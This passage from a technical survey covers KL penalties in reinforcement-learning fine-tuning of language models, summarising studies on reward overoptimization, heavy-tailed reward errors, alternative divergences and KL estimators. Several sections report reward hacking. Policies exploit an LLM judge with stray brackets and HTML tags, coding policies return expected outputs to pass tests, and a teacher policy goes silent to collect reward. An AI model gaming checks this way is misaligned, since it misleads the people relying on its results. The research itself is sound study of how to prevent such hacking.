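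Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied a case where nearly all the important errors occur at a few tokens. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits step by step in a fixed format. They then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on up to seven digits correctly added 49% of pairs of eight-digit numbers.

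The model's failures mostly began when it copied the longer numbers. Where it should have written a comma and one more digit, it tended to close the bracket, as if the number had the familiar length. It never recovered from this mistake. Vassoyan and colleagues use the term "critical tokens" for tokens like these, which decide the final answer and on which the pretrained model is unusually uncertain.

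They define the pretrained model's certainty at a position as

J = (H_max − H)/H_max,

where H is the entropy of its prediction for the next token and H_max is the largest possible entropy. J is 1 when the model is sure and 0 when every token is equally likely. With N = 3, certainty at critical tokens was 0.33 below the average for the other tokens, and with N = 7 it was 0.13 below.

The remedy multiplies each token's log-ratio by its certainty J raised to a power, 150 in the main experiment. A token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the reference where the reference has high certainty and leaves it practically free to explore elsewhere.

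The model with the weighted penalty learned to add eight-digit numbers more accurately than the one with the ordinary penalty. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, but often fell back to its starting value with the ordinary one. The advantage held for exponents from 10 to 500, but performance dropped drastically at 10,000. A further test, averaged over nine random seeds, showed only a slight gain with wide error margins.

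The ordinary penalty was so strong that the result is hard to interpret. Its coefficient was 5, while a correct sum earned a reward of 1. If the loss kept the reward at that scale, the optimal policy could multiply the odds of a deciding choice by at most e^0.2, about 1.22, so a critical token with an initial 70% chance of being right could reach only about 74%. A much smaller ordinary coefficient might have removed most of the problem without any weighting. The experiment therefore shows that a strong uniform penalty can block learning at critical tokens, but it doesn't separate the benefit of weighting the penalty by token from the benefit of weakening it.

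It is also unclear whether the method would carry over to ordinary text. In this task, the pretrained model is almost certain of every token except the critical ones. In prose, it is uncertain wherever several words would do, and most of those choices don't affect the answer. The weighting would loosen the penalty at all of them, which might let the style drift. The weighting also can't help where the reference model is confidently wrong, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty stays near full strength at such a token, although the policy must choose a different one to succeed.

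## Effects on reward overoptimization

Developers who train on human preferences use the KL penalty despite its drawbacks, mainly because a reward model may inaccurately score responses unlike those that labelers compared. An earlier model generated the compared responses and usually becomes the reference, so a penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) should keep the policy producing responses that the reward model scores reliably.

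A developer can also keep the policy near the reference model by stopping training early. The KL penalty is better than early stopping only if it gives more true reward at the same distance from the reference, or lets training go further before quality falls.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 on models from the GPT-3 family. Measuring true quality throughout every run would have required too many human comparisons, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and optimized policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies. Finally, they scored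 the results with the gold model, on a scale where the initial policy averaged 0.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34).

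Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), where the initial policy is the reference:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

Gao and colleagues write α and β for the fitted numbers a and b, but their β is not the penalty coefficient. The first term is the early gain, and the second is the damage from overoptimization. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value of zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope there is infinite.

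The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the predictions extended from about 6 nats to about 10 nats.

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. As their size grew, the coefficient b fell smoothly, while a single value of the coefficient a fitted all the reinforcement learning curves. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

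The shape of these curves partly supports the argument for the penalty. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each additional point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, and the gold score would never fall. Because it did fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Staying near the reference could limit that kind of error, but it can't remove the ordinary noise, which also affects the scores of typical responses.

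KL was a poor measure of how much a policy had been optimized. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same scores. Some changes to a policy raise the KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, and a well-targeted change that adds little KL can alter the policy's behavior a great deal.

### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty coefficients. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, but the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without the penalty, so its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. The proxy score at a given KL was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Because the gold score did not rise too, the penalty must have done more than prevent useless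 drift, and the extra proxy score was mostly error.

This agrees with the exact theory, in which stopping early amounts to choosing a β. The penalty might still be convenient, since it holds the policy at some distance from the reference model without a chosen stopping point. But choosing β well also requires knowing where true quality peaks.

Besides warning about hyperparameters, Gao and colleagues noted that their experiment leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want. They also did not expect their policies to be able to deliberately manipulate the reward model, and advised caution in extrapolating the results to systems that can.

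*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, which scored responses without reasoning first. Scores from a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed that the policy had learned to exploit the Qwen3 judge. Adding a KL penalty made little difference to this reward hacking at any coefficient tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

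Gao and colleagues also considered collecting fresh labels during training. If training covers a total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, their formula predicts an extra gold score of b · d · ln k. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single round, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that score. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. Still, it suggests that fresh labels are a more direct remedy than the penalty, since they correct the reward model on the kinds of outputs the policy has moved toward.

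### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It shows that what a small KL can guarantee in principle depends on how often the reference model produces responses with extremely large errors.

Suppose that the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model. A policy that raises the probability of an error above 100 from one in a million to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains at least 1 point of average proxy reward with a KL of about 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ also gains at least 1 point, but with a KL of only 0.0017 nats. Rarer errors give the same gain with even less KL, and the same argument works for larger gains. A policy can therefore reach any average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily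 close to zero, while its true reward stays at its starting level. As a result, the penalized objective has no maximum for any value of β. The proof of the optimal policy avoids this case by requiring the reward to have an upper limit.

A distribution like this is heavy-tailed: the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, raising the chance of an error above 100 to 1% would take 0.94 nats of KL, and raising the chance of an error above 10,000 to 10⁻⁴ would take about 1.0 nats. Exploiting rarer errors then takes no less KL, and a limit on KL does limit the gain.

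Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero. This holds if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores on the chat responses were approximately normal, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random strings were heavy-tailed, but random strings are a much less realistic reference.

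They also searched directly for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 and its KL by about 13.4 nats. They couldn't search all possible strings, so extreme errors may still exist, but this search found nothing worth exploiting at a small KL.

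The independence assumption fares worse. A reward model that overvalues length or confident phrasing makes errors that depend on the content of the response, and the same features also affect its true quality. Kwa and colleagues show how little dependence it takes. Let the true reward be normally distributed, and let the error average zero at every level of quality but be present only in responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting responses with ever higher proxy scores then picks almost only from this middling group, because only there can a large error raise the score. The true reward of the selected responses can't rise above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, whereas it works out to 1, but optimization stalls either way.)

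They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even though open reward models appear light-tailed. Alternatively, they note, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. Either way, they conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why training on human preferences works as well as it does.

A checker that returns 0 or 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, since no error is larger than 1. Rare mistakes therefore can't produce enormous gains in reward, but a checker that wrongly accepts a common type of answer can still mislead training.

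### When the reference is itself an imitation

The reference also has errors. Developers want the policy to behave like careful human writers, but the reference is a model that learned to predict such writers. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the model without being close to the writers. Suppose the writers never insult a user, but the model does so 0.5% of the time because its data could not entirely rule it out. The model is still a good imitation, since KL(writers‖model) is only 0.005 nats. If the policy is identical to the model, KL(policy‖model) is zero, but KL(policy‖writers) is infinite because the policy sometimes insults users.

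Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that imitates the writers, a slightly longer one imitates them until some new event occurs and then pursues the highest reward. The two programs make identical predictions before that event, so no amount of earlier data can favor either one. The second program's weight relative to the first therefore depends only on how much longer it is. If the addition takes 30 bits, the relative weight is 2⁻³⁰, and a policy that follows the second program has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 21 nats, however long it continues.

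More training data offers little protection. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened increases extremely slowly. They conclude that without a fairly tight limit on the total KL, the fine-tuned model could pursue a flawed reward near-optimally, even if no human in the data ever behaved that way.

No real language model is such a predictor, and the researchers call the assumption unrealistic. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that training would find it. So they looked for the same mechanism in practice, using the open model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the reward. Fixed KL penalties were hard to tune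 because they were either too weak to restrain the policy once it found a high-reward strategy or so strong that it never started learning. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the policy learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5, so short empty turns let the policy fit in more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none. With 10 nats, the policy did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

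The experiment used few runs and a crude reward, and the team discarded one 10-nat policy that hadn't learned to earn much reward. But how the KL is distributed across tokens matters for long responses. Ten nats spread evenly over 5,000 tokens changes the policy only slightly at each token, whereas ten nats concentrated at the start can switch it into a mode that the reference would then continue on its own. With the same 20-nat budget, longer conversations had a larger share of empty teacher turns, although their average KL per token was lower. A low average KL per token is therefore weak evidence that a policy still behaves like its reference.

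Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the data that remains plausible. The probabilities would then add up to less than 1, and the policy would ask a human for help with the remaining probability. They prove that, with high probability, a policy within a given KL budget of this reference is also within that budget of the people the reference imitates. But nobody knows how to compute this reference for a large model, so the proposal is untested.

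### Limiting a different divergence

The weakness that Kwa and colleagues found comes from the logarithm in KL, which makes it cheap to turn a one-in-a-million response into a one-in-a-hundred response. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared probability ratio instead:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

In the heavy-tailed example, raising the chance of an error above 100 from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. For errors above 10,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0017 nats and the chi-squared divergence rises to about 10,000.

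*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for penalizing chi-squared divergence from the reference model. It makes the modest assumption that the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated on the reference model's behavior, and defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the reference model's. It proves that a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

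The reasoning is short if both rewards are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). So

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]/r.

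With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 in the proxy and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain required a divergence of 4, the bound would be −0.25, which would not guarantee any improvement.

Real reward models probably meet the correlation assumption, since a model that predicts labelers' choices on ordinary responses must agree with them to some extent. But the bound weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so it is at least 22,025 for a policy 10 nats from its reference. With r = 0.8, the bound then guarantees an improvement only if the proxy has risen by more than 89 standard deviations. At 1 nat, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations could be enough. The theorem therefore provides almost no assurance at the distances that language-model policies often reach, though the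 penalty may still work well there because the bound describes the worst case.

Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the divergence to occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the action probabilities in each state. The difference matters for agents that act in an environment, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. If a language model writes a single response and the whole response counts as one action, the policy doesn't affect which prompts it sees. The two comparisons then coincide, and their penalty differs from the usual one only in using chi-squared instead of KL.

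One study compared penalties on occupancy measures with penalties on action probabilities in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained against a reward model. It reported that penalties on occupancy measures gave better true reward in all the environments. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to its coefficient than the KL version and often reached a higher true reward. Estimating the divergence between occupancy measures requires an additional network that learns to distinguish the trained policy from the reference policy.

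### Comparing the penalty with gradient regularization

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL penalty with a method that doesn't measure distance from a reference model. The method is based on the idea that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a slight change in the response changes the score a lot. If the true reward varies more gradually, the proxy must be wrong on such a peak. The method therefore penalizes the squared size of the policy gradient, which steers training toward flatter regions.

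Each update takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss on a batch of responses.
2. Move the weights temporarily by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ at the new weights, using the same responses.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε, where γ sets the strength of the regularization.

Computing the second gradient takes little time compared with generating text. In one experiment, it increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

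The two main comparisons used models from the Qwen2.5 family. One used chat instructions from AlpacaFarm and a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged how often the trained policy's responses beat reference answers. The other used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. The first was rule-based, comparing the final answer with the known one and adding points for formatting. The second replaced the answer check with a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was given the correct answer and rated the response from 1 to 5. Accuracy on test problems showed whether the policy had learned mathematics.

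| Task and policy size | Before RL | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
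| GSM8K accuracy, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is the clearest case of hacking. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of the problems before training, but almost none after training without regularization. Ackermann and colleagues saw the judge's scores for the smaller policy rise sharply as it added unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but accuracy was still 17 points lower than with the rule-based reward and the same penalty. With the rule-based reward, the penalty did not help, and it made the smaller policy considerably less accurate.

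These results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every AlpacaFarm run early, based on its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still did better than no regularization. The training algorithm may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues used PPO, whose clipping slows the policy's drift even without a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues took a single gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect, and their unregularized runs may have drifted faster and more erratically. The AlpacaFarm comparison also reports only win rates at the stopping point, so it doesn't show whether the penalty improved true reward at a given KL.

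The margin between gradient regularization and the KL penalty is less certain than it appears in the table. The KL term was in the loss, following GRPO, and Shah and colleagues found that this placement gives a gradient that doesn't match the intended objective. At 3 billion parameters, the team tried only two values of β, 0.05 and 0.1. On GSM8K they tuned neither β, which they set to 0.05, nor the strength of gradient regularization. They tried a higher learning rate for gradient regularization and the unregularized runs, but don't mention trying it for the KL penalty.

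Chance also affected the chat results a lot. When the team repeated the whole pipeline three times at 1.5 billion parameters, with a new supervised model and reward model each time, the win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% for the KL penalty and from 28.3% to 40.2% for gradient regularization. Gradient regularization was ahead in all three repetitions, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but the quality of the starting models mattered much more than the choice of method.

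The theory behind the method doesn't fully apply to language models because it assumes that responses vary continuously and that similar responses have similar true rewards, whereas in mathematics a single wrong digit can make an answer worthless. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the method could favor a region where the proxy is wrong but flat. A judge that consistently overrates long answers might create such a region. The KL penalty, by contrast, permits any flaw that the reference model already produces often.

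### Hacks that a checker accepts

This limitation matters most in coding, where a program can pass its tests without solving the problem, for example by returning the expected outputs directly. If real solutions and hacks both pass, they get the same reward of 1, and the optimal penalized policy keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. Suppose the reference model solves one problem 5% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. Under the optimal policy, one sixth of the passing programs are hacks. On a harder problem that the reference model solves 0.1% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, ten out of eleven are hacks. Raising β reduces the number of programs that pass without changing these fractions.

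*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that policies trained without a penalty drifted away from the reference's mix of real solutions and hacks. Depending on the conditions, the measured share of hacks ended up about 0.10 below what the reference's mix implied in some cases and up to 0.66 above it in others. In one case where training had reduced hacking, raising β to 0.3 eliminated the reduction, and mean accuracy over ten random seeds fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that "KL is not a free defense", because it helps only if the reference's mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

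Some of the lost accuracy may be a normal effect of a strong penalty. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, then at β = 0.3 even the exact optimal policy has only about 28 times the reference model's odds of giving an accepted response. The result still fits the theory, and it implies that the penalty would be useful in the opposite case, where training without it amplifies hacking.

The reference model's mix of behaviors can also be improved directly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied reward hacking in a 7-billion-parameter model whose supervised training data contained examples of hacks. When the team removed those examples before supervised training and ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. This improvement came from cleaner data rather than a KL penalty, but the supervised model is also the usual reference, so the same filtering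 would give a penalty a better model to pull toward.

Another method subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever a detector caught a hack. Increasing that amount reduced hacking from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of coding problems outside the training task, and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Unlike a KL penalty, this method does not penalize a real solution for being unlikely under the reference model, but it works only for hacks that the detector can recognize.

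## Estimating the divergence from samples, and the gradients that follow

The KL divergence is an average over every response the policy could write, and there are far too many to sum. Training software therefore estimates it from the tokens the policy sampled, then computes a gradient from the estimate, which can be wrong even when the estimate itself is accurate.

### Three estimators

Take a single token a, sampled from the policy. Let r now stand for the ratio π_ref(a)/π(a), and R for the reward. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of −log r over such samples. In a 2020 blog post, John Schulman compared three quantities that estimate this average from one sample:

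K1 = −log r
K2 = ½ · (log r)²
K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is an unbiased estimator because its average is, by definition, the divergence. But a single value can be far from that average, and it is negative whenever the policy gives the sampled token a lower probability than the reference does.

K3 adds r − 1 to K1. The average of r over the policy's samples is Σ π(a) · π_ref(a)/π(a) = Σ π_ref(a) = 1, so the added term averages to zero and K3 is unbiased too. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. It helps because r − 1 and K1 have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. K3 is also never negative.

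K2 approximates K3 by keeping only the leading term of its expansion. With x = log r, K3 equals eˣ − 1 − x = x²/2 + x³/6 + …, so K2 is x²/2. The average of K2 is therefore close to the divergence when the two models nearly agree, but biased otherwise.

Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.5 each to "yes" and "no". The table shows each estimator's average, with the standard deviation of a single sample in parentheses.

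| Policy's probability of "yes" | True divergence | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 (0.10) | 0.0050 (0.0005) | 0.0050 (0.0007) |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.368 (0.66) | 0.285 (0.34) | 0.368 (0.67) |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 0.685 (0.22) | 0.259 (0.60) | 0.685 (15.6) |

K1 and K3 are both unbiased, but K3 has much lower variance when the policy has moved only a little from the reference. Over 1,000 independent tokens like those in the first row, the total divergence is 5 nats. The standard deviation of the estimate would be about 3.2 nats with K1 and about 0.02 nats with K3.

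K3 has no advantage over K1 in the second row and is far worse in the third, where the policy outputs "no" once in a thousand samples. K3 is 493 on those samples and 0.19 on the rest. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly rejects the claim that K3 is strictly better than K1. It also warns of severe bias when the two models don't cover the same tokens. If the policy could never output "no", the average of r would be 0.5 instead of 1, and K3 would always be 0.193 although the true divergence would be 0.693.

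Tang and Munos compared the estimators on random distributions over 100 outcomes. K3 had a lower average squared error than K1. K2 had a lower error than K1 with few samples, but its error stopped shrinking as more were added, because averaging doesn't remove its bias.

Some implementations change K1 itself. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes the AlpacaFarm implementation, which replaces negative values of K1 with zero. This lowers the variance but adds bias, which is worst when the policy is close to the reference. In the first row of the table, the average would rise from 0.005 to 0.052, about ten times the true value.

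### Exact sums over the vocabulary

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so software can compute the divergence at a single position exactly, as Σ_a π(a) · log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]. But this requires log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. For 256 responses of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, they take up about 157 gigabytes per model at four bytes each. K1, K2 and K3 need only the log-probability of each sampled token, which takes up about one megabyte per model.

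An exact sum over all possible responses is infeasible. Shah and colleagues mention a compromise that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2025, the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. Rao-Blackwellization is a standard way to lower variance by replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The policy still samples the response, but at each position the estimator replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact sum over the vocabulary.

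In the earlier two-token example, where the models differ at the second position only after "yes", the sequence KL is 0.70 nats. K1, summed over the two tokens, has a standard deviation of 0.99 nats. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.74 nats when the first token is "yes" and 0.37 nats when it is "no", which gives it a standard deviation of 0.11 nats.

### The two parts of the gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and here the estimators stop being interchangeable. Let f(a) be any quantity that depends on the sampled token and on the network's weights. Its average is Σ_a π(a) · f(a), and the weights enter each product twice, through the probability π(a) and through f(a). The product rule, together with ∇π = π · ∇log π, gives

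∇E[f] = E[ f · ∇log π ] + E[ ∇f ].

The sampling part, E[f · ∇log π], accounts for the change in which tokens the policy draws. The integrand part, E[∇f], accounts for the change in f at tokens already drawn. The reward R does not depend on the weights, so its gradient has only the sampling part, which is the ordinary policy gradient.

A KL estimate has both parts, and the usual ways of coding the penalty each keep one:

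- In the reward, the software treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts it from R. The policy gradient then supplies E[f · ∇log π], the sampling part.
- In the loss, automatic differentiation runs through the formula for the estimate, with the sampled tokens held fixed. It can't differentiate the random draw, so it supplies only E[∇f], the integrand part.

Shah and colleagues point out that using the same unbiased estimator in both the reward and the loss recovers the full gradient of the KL divergence, as long as the samples come from the current policy. If the estimator is used in only one of them, the result depends on how its gradient divides between the reward and loss terms.

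### Each estimator in each place

Token probabilities sum to 1, so E[∇log π] = Σ ∇π(a) = 0. Therefore, if every token has the same coefficient on ∇log π, the average gradient is zero, and only differences between tokens' coefficients affect it.

**K1.** The integrand part is the average of ∇(log π − log π_ref), which is E[∇log π], or zero. The whole gradient of the reverse KL must then lie in the sampling part:

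∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ −log r · ∇log π ].

Putting K1 in the reward gives exactly the gradient of the KL divergence in expectation. If K1 is in the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero and doesn't involve the reference model, so it adds noise to the update without penalizing divergence from the reference.

**K2.** Differentiating ½ · (log r)² gives log r · ∇log r. Since the reference is fixed, ∇log r = −∇log π, so the result is −log r · ∇log π. For every sampled token, this equals the gradient from putting K1 in the reward. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but using it in the loss gives an unbiased gradient.

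**K3 in the loss.** Differentiating r − 1 − log r gives (1 − r) · ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

−E[ r · ∇log π ] = −Σ π_ref(a) · ∇log π(a) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the gradient of the forward KL, which takes the reference model as its first argument. Tang and Munos call that direction the reverse KL, so they describe the same result when they say that using K3 in the loss minimizes the reverse KL as Shah and colleagues do when they say it minimizes the forward KL.

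**K3 in the reward.** The sampling part is E[(r − 1 − log r) · ∇log π]. The −log r term contributes the reverse-KL gradient, and the r term contributes minus the forward-KL gradient, by the calculation just made. So the update follows

∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The two-answer example, where the reference gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, illustrates these formulas. Let p be the policy's probability for the correct answer and z its log-odds. Raising z changes log π by 1 − p for the correct answer and by −p for the wrong one, so a coefficient c on ∇log π produces a gradient of p(1 − p) · (c_correct − c_wrong). In the table, positive numbers move the policy back toward the reference and negative numbers move it further away.

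| Estimator and placement | Gradient with respect to z | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss | p(1 − p) · (z − z_ref) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | p − 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| K3 in the reward | p(1 − p) · (z − z_ref) − (p − 0.1) | 0.15 | −0.28 |

When K3 is subtracted from the reward, it pulls the policy toward the reference until p reaches about 0.73, then pushes it away. This happens because K3 is positive whether the policy makes a token more or less likely than the reference does. At p = 0.86, the wrong answer is rare and has a K3 of 3.57, against 1.27 for the correct answer. Subtracting K3 therefore penalizes the wrong answer more and makes it rarer still. K1 would instead give the wrong answer a bonus, since it is negative for a token that the policy has made less likely. K2 has the same defect as K3,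 but starts to push the policy away at p = 0.9.

When K3 is in the reward, its two gradients almost cancel near the reference, so the penalty is very weak there. Below p = 0.1, the penalty pushes p lower, away from the reference, so the reference is not a stable point.

Shah and colleagues tested placing the estimators in the reward and in the loss, using a model small enough to compute the KL gradient exactly. The model generates sequences of zeros and ones, and the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before it. They estimated the gradient of the KL between two such models 200 times, with 1,000 sequences each time. Only K1 in the reward had a consistently small bias. K3 in the reward had the largest bias, and K1 in the loss had fairly low variance but high bias.

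### Where K3 in the loss leads

The penalty that GRPO made popular thus pulls toward the reference, but along a different gradient from the one the objective calls for. For a single choice, training converges to the policy that maximizes E[R] − β · KL(π_ref‖π). Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a common constant ν gives the formula that Tang and Munos report:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (ν − R(y)),

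where ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-answer example, the reward's gradient p(1 − p) has to equal β · (p − 0.1), which is a quadratic equation in p.

| β | Correct answer's probability, reverse KL | Correct answer's probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | practically 1 | 0.99 |

Under reverse KL the wrong answer's odds shrink exponentially as β falls, but under forward KL its probability shrinks only in proportion to β. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that small values of β turn a slight preference into a near certainty. In their case of two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, setting β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely under reverse KL, but only about 200 times as likely under forward KL. Their argument about the optimum is therefore much weaker for recipes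 that put K3 in the loss.

The same change weakens the protection against reward hacking. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of about 2% under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. Policies rarely sample a one-in-a-million response, so training may never find it, but if it did, the forward-KL penalty would do little to stop the policy from exploiting it. Under forward KL, as under reverse KL, responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds under the reference.

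Liu and colleagues compare the two gradients by their coefficients on ∇log π, which are −log r for the correct gradient and 1 − r when K3 is used as the loss. The coefficients agree to first order when r is near 1. As the policy makes a token far more likely than the reference does, −log r keeps growing while 1 − r levels off at 1. When the policy makes a token far less likely than the reference does, 1 − r becomes much more negative than −log r. If the reference gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, −log r is −6.2 and 1 − r is −499. Liu and colleagues also show that the variance of 1 − r is the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the policy, which is 1.8 when the policy gives that token 0.1 and 249 when it gives it 0.001.

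Liu and colleagues suggest a squared-error penalty, like the one used for MiniMax-01, when stability matters most, because its coefficient stays between −1 and 1. The penalty's gradient also differs from that of the reverse KL.

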